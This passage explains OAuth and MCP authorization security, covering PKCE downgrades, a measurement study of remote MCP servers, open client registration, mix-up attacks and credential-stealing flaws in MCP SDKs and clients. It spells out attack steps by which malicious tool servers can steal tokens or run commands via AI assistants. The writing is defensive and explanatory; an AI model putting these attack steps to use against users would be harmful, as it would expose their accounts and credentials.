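Suppose a malicious program on Ana's computer intercepts the code in step 3. To get a token, the program also needs the verifier, which the assistant has not yet sent. Even if the program has seen the challenge, it cannot calculate the verifier from it, and the verifier has too many possible values (2^256) to guess.

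The standard also allows a weaker method, `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. This stops a thief who sees only the response, but not one who has also read the request. Sakimura and colleagues kept `plain` for compatibility and advised against using it, but it is the default if a client sends a challenge without naming a method.

Lodderstedt and colleagues now require PKCE for public clients and recommend it for clients that have secrets. PKCE also prevents an attacker from inserting Ana's code into his own session with the assistant, because the assistant would send the verifier from his session, which does not match her challenge.

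PKCE ties the code to whoever started the request, which does not help if the attacker started it. He can make up a verifier, put the matching challenge in the link he sends Ana, and redeem the code if he gets it. Connect2id, a maker of OAuth server software, describes real attacks of this kind on users of a Microsoft command-line tool. The attackers disguised a prepared authorization request as a check that the visitor was human. After the victim logged in, the redirect to the victim's own computer failed with an error, as the attackers intended, and the victim gave them the address containing the code. Microsoft could not distinguish these requests from legitimate ones. Connect2id knows of no reliable defense within the protocol that would work everywhere.

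### Downgrading PKCE

PKCE was standardized in 2015, three years after OAuth 2.0, and the standard let authorization servers keep accepting clients that did not use it. Such a server performs the PKCE check only if the request contained a challenge, so an attacker who can alter the request may be able to switch off PKCE by deleting `code_challenge`.

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe one way to exploit this. While Ana's assistant is waiting for her code, the attacker starts a flow with the same assistant on his own device, deletes the challenge and obtains a code for his own calendar. He then sends Ana's browser to the assistant's callback address with that code. The assistant submits it with Ana's verifier, but the server has no challenge on record for that code, so it ignores the verifier. Ana's assistant is now connected to the attacker's calendar and may write her appointments into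 it. Checking `state` properly would prevent this, but many clients do not do so.

The authorization server can close the gap by always requiring PKCE. If it still has to serve older clients, it must at least reject any token request that includes a verifier when the code was issued without a challenge. MCP also requires the client to refuse to continue if the server's published metadata lacks the field `code_challenge_methods_supported`. But that field lists only the methods the server supports, so a server that treats PKCE as optional passes the check.

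### Tests on remote MCP servers

Researchers at Fudan University and Central South University tested whether operators of MCP servers had learned from these failures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, began with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the public internet. They sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection and kept those that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, they found one that was not really an MCP server. They then narrowed the set:

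| Stage | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates from the search engines | 28,715 |
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers advertising dynamic client registration | 1,118 |
| Servers tested from start to finish | 119 |

Most of the last reduction came from removing 387 duplicates and 573 servers that the researchers could not test. Among the untestable servers, 316 were behind corporate access controls and 207 failed to connect or run properly.

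The researchers connected an ordinary MCP client, Copilot in the VS Code editor, and recorded its traffic with a tool that can also alter requests. They removed the PKCE challenge or changed its method to `plain`, replaced the redirect URI with an attacker's address, and resubmitted used authorization codes. They used their own accounts and checked every alert by hand. The manual checks mattered most for the redirect test, where 25 alerts were false because the tool followed only five redirects and missed checks that came later.

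The rates do not describe MCP servers in general. Zhou and colleagues selected servers that support dynamic registration because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. A company that approves every client individually may well check redirect URIs more strictly. The search engines also miss many servers on private networks or behind firewalls.

Of the 119 servers, 81 failed the PKCE test by accepting a request with no challenge or with the `plain` method. Those servers may still refuse a stolen code, because MCP clients must send a challenge and a server that supports PKCE must enforce any challenge it receives. The weakness matters when a client neglects PKCE or when an attacker can change the request.

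Twenty-eight servers, some of them among the 81, accepted a redirect URI that did not match the registered one, a flaw Zhou and colleagues call an open redirect. Fifteen accepted any domain the attacker chose. The other 13 had weaker forms of the flaw, such as accepting a path that did not exist on the registered site. Six servers accepted a used code again, which OAuth has forbidden since 2012. A thief who found a used code in a log or browser history could redeem it on those servers, unless PKCE prevented it.

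One server, which let AI tools create, edit and delete documents in a user's workspace, had the first two flaws. The researchers wrote a link with an attacker's address as the redirect URI and no PKCE challenge. If a victim approved the request, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could exchange it without a verifier and take over the account. The vulnerability is publicly listed as CVE-2025-69898.

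Zhou and colleagues present this as an open redirect made worse by the missing PKCE requirement. Exact matching of the redirect URI would have stopped this link, but requiring PKCE would not, because an attacker who wrote the whole link could have included his own challenge. The 15 servers that accepted any domain are therefore a more serious finding than the 81 that did not require PKCE. Their flaw is a cruder form of the one behind Covert Redirect, since the attacker does not need an open redirector on the client's site. Exact matching would still leave most of the 119 servers exposed, because they also let anyone register a new client with any redirect URI.

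## How the server identifies the program asking for access

Exact matching protects Ana only if an honest party supplied the address that the authorization server has on file. The server uses the client's `client_id` to look up that address and the name it shows her. Both come from registration, which gives the client its `client_id`.

### Registration by hand

Traditionally, a developer registers a client by hand. The maker of Ana's assistant opens an account with her calendar company, enters the program's name, logo and redirect URI in a form, and receives a `client_id`. Nobody can change the redirect URI without access to that account, and the company knows whom to contact or block if the program misbehaves.

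Each maker has to register with each authorization server, so 100 makers of assistants would need a million registrations to support 10,000 servers. They also could not complete all of these in advance. Carleton and Parecki (2025) point out in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* that a server may not exist yet when a client ships, and that the client's maker and the server's operator may not have heard of each other until a user connects the two. Users could register the client themselves, but Ana would have to find her calendar company's developer pages, fill in the form and copy the resulting identifier into her assistant.

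### The Google Docs worm

Registration by hand does not guarantee an honest name either. On May 3, 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails in which someone, possibly a person they knew, appeared to share a document. *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs* (Zdrnja, 2017) reports that the link led to Google's real authorization page, with the attacker's `client_id` in the address. The page asked users to let a program called "Google Docs" read, send, delete and manage their email and manage their contacts. Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos clicked "allow" and ended up on a site unrelated to Google, though its address began with `googledocs`.

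The program then used the victim's contact list to send the same email to more people, according to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017). Google stopped the campaign within an hour by removing the fake pages and applications, and revoked the attacker's access. It said the worm had affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. The news site TNW, quoted in Fordham University's *Google provides explanation on recent Google Docs campaign* (2017), put that at roughly a million people, but the true number may be lower because Google gave only an upper limit. In July 2017, Google added new user warnings and a more thorough verification process for apps, according to The Verge Today's *Google rolls out new protections against phishing plugins*.

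People gave the worm's program the access it requested because they trusted its name, which Google had let the attacker choose. The attacker did not need to steal a password, exploit an open redirector or intercept a code.

### Dynamic client registration

Google could tighten its checks because every developer had to come to it first. Dynamic client registration removes that step. Richer, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, standardized it for software whose developers cannot know in advance which organizations will run the servers it connects to. The client sends a description of itself to the authorization server and gets a `client_id` back at once. An attacker who wants to pass for Ana's assistant can do the same:

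```
POST /register
Host: login.calendar.example
Content-Type: application/json

{ "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://attacker.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://attacker.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none" }
```

The last field declares a public client. The authorization server stores the description and replies with a new identifier, for example `client-7301`.

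A server may restrict registration to developers who hold a special access token. But Richer and colleagues write that the server "should" accept requests without one, so that any client can connect. They call the descriptions "self-asserted" and warn that a rogue client may copy another program's name and logo. The server must take "appropriate steps" against this, but the standard only suggests what those steps might be:

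| Field | What a stranger can enter | Suggested check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `client_name` | Any name, including another program's | Warn users about clients that registered automatically, especially new ones |
| `logo_uri` | The address of any image | Warn users if the logo and the redirect URI are on different sites |
| `redirect_uris` | Any HTTPS address, an address on the user's computer, or a private address that opens an app | Refuse a known software identifier that arrives with different addresses |
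| `policy_uri` | A link to any page, including one that installs malware | Scan the page, and check that it is on the same site as the redirect URI |

An attacker can get around most of these checks by hosting a copy of the logo on the same domain as his redirect URI and leaving out the software identifier, which is optional. A software statement, which is a description of the client signed by its developer or another organization, would be better evidence, but the server has to know whose signatures to trust.

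### Why PKCE does not stop an attacker with his own client

Once he has registered, the attacker can follow the OAuth flow correctly from start to finish:

1. He makes up a code verifier and calculates the matching challenge.
2. He writes an authorization request with `client-7301`, his redirect URI and his challenge, and sends Ana the link.
3. Ana sees her calendar company's real page, which asks whether "Example Assistant" may read her calendar. She approves.
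4. The authorization server finds that the redirect URI exactly matches the registered one, and sends the code to `attacker.example`.
5. The attacker submits the code with his verifier and receives a token for Ana's calendar.

PKCE does not stop an attacker who registers his own client, because he began the request himself. A client secret would not help either, because the server would have issued it to him. Strict comparison of redirect URIs catches an attacker who uses the real assistant's `client_id`, but it does not catch this one, because his redirect URI matches his own registration.

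Zhou and colleagues found a vulnerability to this attack in an MCP server that gives AI coding tools access to an application's error reports. The server issued a valid `client_id` to an anonymous registrant that supplied an attacker's redirect URI. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26390.

### Open registration on real MCP servers

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that supported dynamic registration. Of these, 114 accepted any redirect URI from an anonymous registrant, and 12 accepted authorization requests with a `client_id` that nobody had registered, such as `evil_client_id`. Seventy-two did not show the user where the authorization code would go. The researchers checked this by opening prepared links and looking at the pages, since recorded traffic does not show what a user sees. Only 46% of the OAuth-protected servers in the study advertised dynamic registration, so the figure of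 114 does not describe OAuth-protected servers in general.

It is also debatable whether accepting any redirect URI is a flaw. A server with no record of Ana's assistant has no list of correct addresses to check against, and the 2015 standard recommends letting unknown programs register. Zhou and colleagues advise servers to accept only approved patterns of redirect URI, but somebody has to approve the patterns, which brings back much of the work of manual registration.

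Zhou and colleagues nevertheless count all 114 servers as flawed, and seven of the nine vulnerabilities for which they obtained CVE numbers are of this kind. The standard partly supports this judgment, since it requires servers to act against impersonation. The clearest failures are servers that accept any redirect URI and hide it from the user. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many did both, but their separate counts of 114 and 72 out of 119 servers mean that at least 67 must have. On those servers, Ana would see a name that the attacker chose but not the redirect address that might expose him.

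Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the redirect URI's hostname to be displayed, although this requirement appears in a passage about a newer registration method. Even then, Ana has to know which hostname to expect. The worm's address, which began with `googledocs`, might have reassured people.

Open registration also causes trouble when nobody is attacking. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a user who installs Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and on a Mac creates two separate registrations, so an administrator may see thousands of records for one program. Anyone can fill up the database, because the server stores a record for each stranger who asks. If the server deletes old records, it can tell a client that its identifier has expired only by redirecting the browser to an address it can no longer verify, which would make the server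 an open redirector. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, adds that these registrations cannot be traced to a developer or organization that someone could hold accountable.

### Client ID metadata documents

For MCP, Carleton and Parecki proposed a method that the social network Bluesky already used. The client's identifier is a web address, and a file at that address describes the client:

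```
{ "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"] }
```

If Ana's assistant runs on its maker's servers, the process works like this:

1. The maker publishes the file at `https://assistant.example/client.json`.
2. The assistant reads the authorization server's published metadata and looks for `client_id_metadata_document_supported`, which indicates that the server accepts such identifiers.
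3. It sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, with the file's address as the `client_id`.
4. Ana logs in, and the server fetches the file over HTTPS.
5. The server checks that the `client_id` in the file is identical to the address it fetched, and that the file lists the redirect URI from the request.
6. It shows Ana the client's name and the hostname `assistant.example`. If she approves, the flow continues as usual.

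An attacker who uses the assistant's identifier now fails at step 5, because he cannot add his redirect URI to a file on `assistant.example`. He can publish his own file with the same name and logo, but its address will be on a site he controls. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) recommends showing the hostname of the `client_id` on the approval page so that users can notice the different site.

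The file proves that its publisher controls a web address, but not that the publisher is honest. Whoever wrote the Google Docs worm could have published one too. Parecki and Smith note that the name and logo are still only the client's own claims. A server may therefore show just the hostname, or display names only for clients that its staff have reviewed.

The address gives the server a basis for deciding which clients to trust. A company can admit only clients on domains it has approved. A server open to everyone can treat recently registered domains with suspicion, or show an extra warning to the first 100 users of a new client. The server can also recognize the same program each time, because all copies of the assistant share one identifier.

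That identifier is only as secure as the domain. If the maker lets `assistant.example` expire, whoever buys it can take over the assistant's identity. The maker can also change the file after Ana has approved the program. Parecki and Smith suggest that server operators fetch the file again periodically and consider asking for fresh consent after significant changes, but leave the details to each operator.

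### Programs on the user's own computer

Suppose instead that the assistant is a desktop program and receives the code at an address on Ana's computer. Its file then lists something like `http://127.0.0.1/callback`, which means "this computer" on every machine. Carleton and Parecki describe how a malicious program can exploit this:

1. It starts an authorization request with the real assistant's `client_id`.
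2. It listens on Ana's computer at the port where the response will arrive.
3. Ana approves the request, and the program receives the code.

The server has fetched the genuine file, and Ana has seen the correct name and hostname. PKCE does not help, because the malicious program started the request and has the verifier. The program also does not need the real assistant's usual port, because authorization servers must allow the port to vary on the user's own computer.

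The attacker first has to get Ana to run his program, which is harder than getting her to click a link. Dynamic registration has the same weakness, so metadata documents do not make it worse. MCP recommends extra warnings for clients that use only local addresses, but Ana would see the same warning for her real assistant.

A stronger defense is for the assistant's maker to vouch for each copy of the program. In the scheme that the Model Context Protocol blog describes, Ana logs in to the maker's service, which issues a short-lived signed statement. The assistant presents the statement to the authorization server, which verifies it with the maker's published key. Carleton and Parecki concede that a malicious program could still relay requests to the maker's signing service. Operating systems could make this harder by certifying which program is running, but this is not available everywhere,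 and the MCP project has left it for later.

### Fetching an address chosen by a stranger

In step 4, the authorization server sends a request to whatever address the client supplied. An attacker can exploit this through server-side request forgery, in which he makes a server send requests that he could not send himself. For example, he might use as his `client_id` the address of an administration page inside the calendar company's network, which the authorization server may be able to reach even though he cannot. A harmless-looking public name can also point to an internal machine.

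Parecki and Smith therefore forbid servers to fetch anything from internal and other special-purpose network addresses. They also forbid servers to follow redirects automatically, since an allowed address could redirect them to a forbidden one. They recommend reading at most 5 kilobytes, so that nobody can tie up a server with an enormous file. Carleton and Parecki advise fetching the file only after the user has logged in, which stops anonymous visitors from triggering requests.

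Dynamic registration already carried some of this risk. Richer and colleagues suggest that servers download the pages and images behind a client's links to check them for malware. Metadata documents make such downloads a routine part of identifying a client, so many more servers will need the protections.

When the IETF working group considered adopting the draft, Neil (2025) wrote on its mailing list that it sounded like "a security nightmare". He supported adoption anyway, because he saw the need and thought the problems were solvable. He would have preferred a signed software statement to a plain file, since trusted organizations could then vouch for clients to authorization servers, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites to browsers.

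### From recommendation to deprecation in MCP

MCP recommended dynamic registration in March 2025, almost ten years after the standard warned about impersonation. The November 2025 revision recommended metadata documents instead and made dynamic registration optional. In July 2026 the project deprecated it, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* now directs new implementations to metadata documents. The project could remove dynamic registration no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol.

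Software is changing more slowly than the rules. Archestra's *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, calls dynamic registration a basic requirement for remote servers and says Claude Desktop, Cursor and other MCP clients expect it to work. Nobody appears to have published a count of servers that support metadata documents. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026) sets out a test of whether different vendors' clients and authorization servers can use these documents with one another, so some vendors were at least preparing to support them by July 2026.

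The specification for metadata documents is also unfinished. Parecki and Smith published the third revision of the working group's draft in November 2026, but MCP still refers to the group's first version, from October 2025. MCP's example file contains the field `token_endpoint_auth_method`, which the newer draft advises against because it commits a client to a single way of proving its identity.

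During the transition, Model Context Protocol clients should use an existing registration if they have one, then a metadata document if the server supports it, and dynamic registration only if neither option is available. If none of these works, the client should ask the user for an identifier. An attacker can ignore this order. If Ana's calendar company adds support for metadata documents but keeps open registration for older clients, the attacker can still register as "Example Assistant" with his own redirect URI.

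## How the client finds the right authorization server

Registration identifies Ana's assistant to the calendar company's authorization server. The assistant also has to identify the server. In the 2012 flow, the redirect that brings back the code contains only `code` and `state`, so it does not show which server issued the code. This does not matter while a client uses a single provider, but once it uses two, a dishonest provider can trick the client into sending it codes issued by the other.

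### The mix-up attack

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, describe this as a mix-up attack. Suppose that Ana's assistant supports her calendar company and also a note-taking service, which an attacker runs. It uses the same redirect URI for both and records in her browser session which one she chose. The attack begins when she connects the note-taking service:

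1. The assistant records her choice and sends her browser to `login.attacker.example` with a fresh `state`.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to `login.calendar.example`. It copies the `state` but substitutes the `client_id` that the assistant uses at the calendar company, which is not secret.
3. Ana sees her calendar company's real login page and approves.
4. The calendar company's server sends the code to the assistant's genuine redirect URI, with the correct `state`.
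5. The assistant looks up its record, concludes that the code came from the note-taking service, and sends it to the attacker's server to exchange it for a token.

If the assistant is a public client, the attacker can now exchange the code at the calendar company and read Ana's calendar. If the assistant has a secret with the calendar company, he can start his own session with the assistant, choose the calendar company and insert Ana's code. Exact matching of redirect URIs does not prevent this, because the code goes to the right client. PKCE does not protect a public client either, because the attacker copies the assistant's challenge in step 2 and the assistant sends him the matching verifier in step 5.

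In the main version of the attack, Ana chooses her calendar company and her browser goes there, so she has no reason to wonder why a note-taking service sent her to it. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network changes her choice to the note-taking service on its way to the assistant, then changes the assistant's reply so that her browser still goes to the calendar company. This works only if he can alter that first exchange. Fett and colleagues thought this realistic in 2016, because browsers tried unencrypted connections by default and the exchange contained no password that would have made encryption seem necessary.

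### What the formal analysis proved

Fett and colleagues found the attack while trying to prove that OAuth was secure. They used a mathematical model of the web in which browsers, servers and attackers exchange messages. It covers details such as browser windows, cookies, redirects and scripts. The attacker may control the network and take over browsers, clients and authorization servers, but he cannot break encryption. The researchers added all four of OAuth's ways to obtain a token, running at the same time, and assumed that everyone followed the security recommendations of the day. They then tried to prove three properties:

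- Authorization: an attacker cannot get access to an honest user's data.
- Authentication: an attacker cannot log in to a client as an honest user.
- Session integrity: an attacker cannot make a client use his account or data in place of the user's.

The attempt turned up four attacks:

| Attack | Cause | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 307 redirect | After login, the authorization server redirects with HTTP status 307, which makes the browser send the password on to the client | Use status 303, which drops the submitted form |
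| Mix-up | The response does not identify the authorization server | Add the server's identity to the response |
| State leak | The client's callback page links to another site, and the browser reveals `state` to that site | Accept each `state` only once and limit what the browser reveals |
| Naïve session integrity | The client works out which server answered from the redirect URI alone | Record the user's choice in the session |

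After adding the repairs to the model, the researchers proved all three properties. This was the first such proof for OAuth in a detailed model of the web, and it holds even if the user's first request to the client is unencrypted. It does not cover OpenID Connect, which adds its own features, or software that ignores the recommendations. The researchers also tried the attacks on real software. The mix-up attack worked against `mod_auth_openidc`, a module for the Apache web server, and `pyoidc`, a Python library.

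### An issuer in the response

To repair the mix-up, the authorization server adds its identifier, the issuer, to the redirect:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://assistant.example/callback
    ?code=K7f2
    &state=q81z
    &iss=https://login.calendar.example
```

The assistant recorded that Ana chose `https://login.attacker.example`. The `iss` value in the response is different, so the assistant discards the code instead of sending it to the attacker. The attacker cannot change `iss`, because the calendar company's server writes it and the response travels over encrypted connections.

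The repair adds one value to one message, but it took years to become a standard. The researchers' analysis led to the first OAuth Security Workshop, in Darmstadt in November 2015, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability*. By 2016 the IETF's working group had a draft containing `iss`. The finished standard, RFC 9207, came out in March 2022, more than six years after the workshop. (RFCs are the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its standards.)

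A client can also protect itself without changing the servers by using a different redirect URI for each one. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if the client checks that the response arrived at the URI for the server it recorded choosing, and stops if it did not. The draft also describes how the mix-up attack extends to platforms where outsiders can contribute tools, which include some AI agent services.

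### The same confusion in signed credentials

A second formal analysis found a related flaw in how clients prove their identity. Instead of a shared secret, a client can send the authorization server a short statement signed with its private key. The statement includes an audience, which identifies the server it is for. The older standards let clients use the address of the server's token endpoint (where clients exchange codes for tokens) as the audience. But a server can claim any address as its token endpoint, so an attacker's server can publish this:

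```
{ "issuer": "https://login.attacker.example",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.calendar.example/token" }
```

When the assistant identifies itself to the attacker's server, it signs a statement addressed to the calendar company. The attacker forwards the statement to the calendar company to impersonate the assistant. According to Würtele and colleagues, the attack works only if the assistant uses the same `client_id` and key at both servers. The assistant must also identify itself to the attacker somewhere other than the token endpoint, such as where clients cancel tokens, because an actual token request would go straight to the calendar company.

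Jones notes that an attacker can arrange matching identifiers if the client registers dynamically, because the attacker's server then chooses the `client_id`. The attacker doesn't need to do this if an assistant uses a client ID metadata document, because the assistant then has the same `client_id` at every authorization server. If the document lists a single public key, the assistant also has the same key at every server.

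*Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the draft that became RFC 10070, requires the authorization server's issuer identifier as the only audience value. Authorization servers must reject any client authentication JWT with a different audience. Jones explains on his blog, Musings on Digital Identity, that OAuth had no issuer identifiers when he and others wrote the original rule.

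Software makers repaired their products much faster than the working group repaired the standard:

- September 20, 2024: researchers at the University of Stuttgart privately report the flaw, which they found while analyzing a login standard called OpenID Federation.
- December 2024: software makers, including Connect2id and Duende, fix their products.
- February 25, 2025: the OpenID Foundation makes the flaw public.
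- May 4, 2026: the finished text goes to the RFC Editor, who prepares standards for publication.
- November 7, 2026: the RFC Editor announces RFC 10070, according to the mailing-list archive of the IETF (2026).

Gehrke's University of Stuttgart press release *Audience Injection* (2026) credits the researchers and standards bodies with developing new standards "within just a few months". That is fair for some OpenID specifications, which changed before the end of 2024, but RFC 10070 took more than two years. In May 2026 Jones conceded that the authors had meant to update the specifications quickly but had already needed 20 months.

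Publishing the new rule does not fully solve the problem either. Jones and colleagues expect updated clients to work with older servers, but warn that some older clients will fail with servers that enforce the rule. Würtele and colleagues are less optimistic about older servers, because some accept only their token endpoint as the audience. For these, they recommend that the client use a separate key for each server.

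### How an MCP client finds the login service

A traditional OAuth client uses a malicious authorization server only if its developers add one or let others add one. An MCP client gets the address of the authorization server from each tool server it connects to. Anyone who persuades a user to connect a tool therefore also chooses the authorization server. In 2016, getting a client to use a malicious authorization server was one of the harder conditions for an attacker to meet.

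MCP builds this step on Protected Resource Metadata, a standard that took its authors from August 2016 to April 2025 to complete, according to Musings on Digital Identity. The 401 response to the assistant's first request leads it to a file that lists the authorization servers the MCP server accepts:

```
{ "resource": "https://mcp.calendar.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.calendar.example"] }
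```

The assistant picks one and looks for that server's metadata file at a standard path, then at the path that OpenID Connect uses if it finds nothing there:

```
{ "issuer": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "authorization_endpoint":
      "https://login.calendar.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.calendar.example/token",
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true }
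```

From here the assistant proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that `issuer` is identical to the address it took from the first file.
2. It records the issuer together with the PKCE verifier and `state` for this request.
3. It opens `authorization_endpoint` in Ana's browser, where she logs in and approves.
4. When the code arrives, it compares `iss` in the response with the issuer it recorded.
5. It sends the code, the verifier and the MCP server's address to `token_endpoint`, and receives a token.

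The assistant cannot check `token_endpoint` directly. Even an honest provider may put it on a different domain from its issuer. Google, for example, uses `accounts.google.com` for one and `oauth2.googleapis.com` for the other. The assistant has to rely on the comparisons in steps 1 and 4, and it needs both, because an attacker can write his metadata in two ways:

| What the attacker's metadata contains | Comparison in step 1 | Comparison in step 4 |
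| --- | --- | --- |
| His own issuer, the calendar company's login page, his own token endpoint | Finds nothing wrong | Reveals the attack, if the calendar company sends `iss` |
| The calendar company's issuer and login page, his own token endpoint | Reveals the attack | Finds nothing wrong |

If the assistant misses the attack, Ana logs in on the calendar company's real page, and the assistant then sends her authorization code to the attacker. This works only if the calendar company recognizes the `client_id`, which it will if the assistant uses a metadata document. The `resource` parameter should limit the token to the attacker's own tool, but it may not protect Ana, because the attacker can list his own page as the `authorization_endpoint`, change the `resource` value there, and forward her browser to the calendar company.

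### The flaw in the official Python SDK

The MCP project publishes software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* (Belt, 2026) showed that the Python SDK accepted whatever issuer and endpoints the metadata contained. Belt, a penetration tester, built a malicious MCP server and a test client that repeated the SDK's login steps using the SDK's own functions. The client sent the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and its credentials to the attacker's server.

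Belt reported this to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate. A public request to make RFC 9207 checks mandatory in MCP already covered the underlying problem. Belt then published the details before a fix was available.

The SDK's maintainers released a fix on September 7, 2026. At the end of that month, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported on the maintainers' security advisory and on Cycode, the security company credited with reporting the flaw. Cycode had used the stolen values to obtain a working token in a test. The flaw affected programs that used the SDK as a client to log in to remote MCP servers. It was present in the 1.x line from version 1.9.1 until the fix in 1.30.0, and in the 2.x line from the first release, 2.0.0, until the fix in 2.2.0.

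PKCE did not help, because it stops an attacker who has the authorization code but not the verifier, and here the client sent the attacker both. The client also sent its client secret, which keeps working until somebody changes it.

In the fixed versions, the client determines which authorization server to expect before fetching any metadata, and it rejects metadata from a different issuer. However, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=" for `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, two SDK components that log in with a program's own credentials and involve no user.

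When no user is involved, the client sends its credentials straight to the token endpoint. It does not open a browser, so it never receives a redirect that could carry `iss`. A malicious MCP server can direct the client to the attacker's authorization server, and step 1 passes because that server's metadata correctly lists its own issuer. Only the developer knows which service the credentials belong to, and they record it in the `issuer=` setting. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 for the components that work without a user and 6.5 where a person has to start the login.

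Developers could easily miss the extra step. Version 1.30.0 warns about a missing issuer, but The Hacker News points out that Python hides this type of warning by default. An older component, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no issuer setting, so developers have to replace it. They also need to delete stored client registrations once, because the older records are not tied to a particular authorization server. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its owner should change the client secret and revoke its tokens.

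Belt calls the attack a classic mix-up, and it has the same result, since the client sends one server's authorization code to another. In the 2016 attack, the client had the correct addresses of both servers but confused them because the response did not identify the server that sent it. The attacker had to redirect the user's browser or alter network traffic. In the SDK flaw, the attacker supplied the wrong addresses in files the client requested from him.

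The later attack could also expose more, because the SDK could send the real service's secret to the attacker, in some cases without any user present. In 2016 the client sent the attacker's server whatever secret it shared with that server, so its secret at the honest server stayed safe. The 2016 attack exploited a gap in the standard, but by 2026 the IETF had published rules for both comparisons. The machine-to-machine case is an exception because it also depends on a setting the developer has to supply.

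### Login addresses that run commands

A login address can cause harm before the client sends any credentials. `mcp-remote` is a program that lets AI applications built for local MCP servers connect to remote servers. To log the user in, it took `authorization_endpoint` from the server's metadata and passed it to the operating system to open in a browser, without first checking that it was an ordinary web address.

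A malicious server could put a command in that field instead, and on Windows the user's computer would run it. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025. It affected versions 0.0.5 through 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. An attacker who can run commands on Ana's computer doesn't need to steal a calendar token, because he may be able to read everything her assistant has stored there.

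Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* describes a similar flaw in `use-mcp`, a library for connecting web pages to MCP servers. The researchers supplied a login address that began with `javascript:`, which browsers treat as a script to run. In a test on Cloudflare's page for trying out AI models, the script took control of the page that had opened it. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports vulnerabilities in most mainstream MCP clients, including Gemini CLI, VS Code and Windsurf. These findings led to four CVE entries.

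Comparing issuers does not prevent these attacks, because metadata with a consistent issuer can still contain a harmful address. The client must check that a login address begins with `https:` and must never pass it to a program that could interpret it as a command.

A server can also supply an address through a redirect. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) lists a separate flaw in the Python SDK, which followed redirects from an MCP server to any other site. If the developer had configured an API key as a custom header, the SDK sent the key to that site too.

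### The July 2026 rule on issuers

Kale (2026) notes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the four main SDKs supported MCP's current revision on July 28, 2026, the day it was released. But the Python SDK's issuer checks arrived about six weeks later. Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that the revision leaves more of the enforcement to developers.

Before the client sends the code anywhere, the rules of Model Context Protocol require it to apply this table:

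| Metadata promises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The comparison is exact, so an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. The client also compares the issuer in error messages, and if it is wrong, the client must not show the user the error text, which an attacker might have written. Model Context Protocol adds that the comparison gives no protection if the recorded issuer came from metadata the client had not validated, as in the second version of the attack on Ana.

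The check in the third row stops a mix-up attack. During the attack, the assistant treats the attacker's server as the one it is using, so it looks in the attacker's metadata for a statement that the server sends `iss`, which the attacker will leave out. If the calendar company sends `iss` anyway, the assistant compares it with the issuer it expected and detects the attack from the mismatch. RFC 9207 leaves this case to each client's policy, while MCP requires the comparison.

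If the calendar company does not send `iss`, the last row applies and the assistant sends Ana's code to the attacker, even though it has followed every rule in the table. The protection depends on the calendar company's server, and MCP only says that authorization servers "should" send `iss`. Requiring clients to reject responses without `iss` would cut users off from every service whose authorization server does not yet send it. Model Context Protocol expects a future revision to change the "should" to a "must", but does not give a date. Until then, clients will continue to accept responses without `iss` from servers that do not advertise support for it.

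Using a separate redirect URI for each server is harder in MCP than in ordinary OAuth. It works when the calendar company has registered only the address the assistant uses with it, but a client ID metadata document gives every authorization server the same list of addresses. The calendar company would therefore also accept the address the assistant reserves for the attacker's server, and a code sent there would match the assistant's record. To avoid this, the assistant's maker would have to publish a separate file for each authorization server, including ones it has never heard of.

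Passing every check shows only that the metadata and the response belong to the same authorization server. A malicious tool can send Ana to a copy of her calendar company's login page at `login.attacker.example`, with metadata and an `iss` value that match that address. The assistant's checks will pass, and Ana can protect her password only by noticing the wrong address in her browser.

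## Linking an authorization to the user who started it

An authorization code can come from the right server, reach the right client and still give the wrong person access. Ana's assistant has many users, so when a code arrives, it has to work out which user's account to connect the calendar to. It can get this wrong if one person starts the request and another approves it.

### The 2009 flaw in OAuth 1.0

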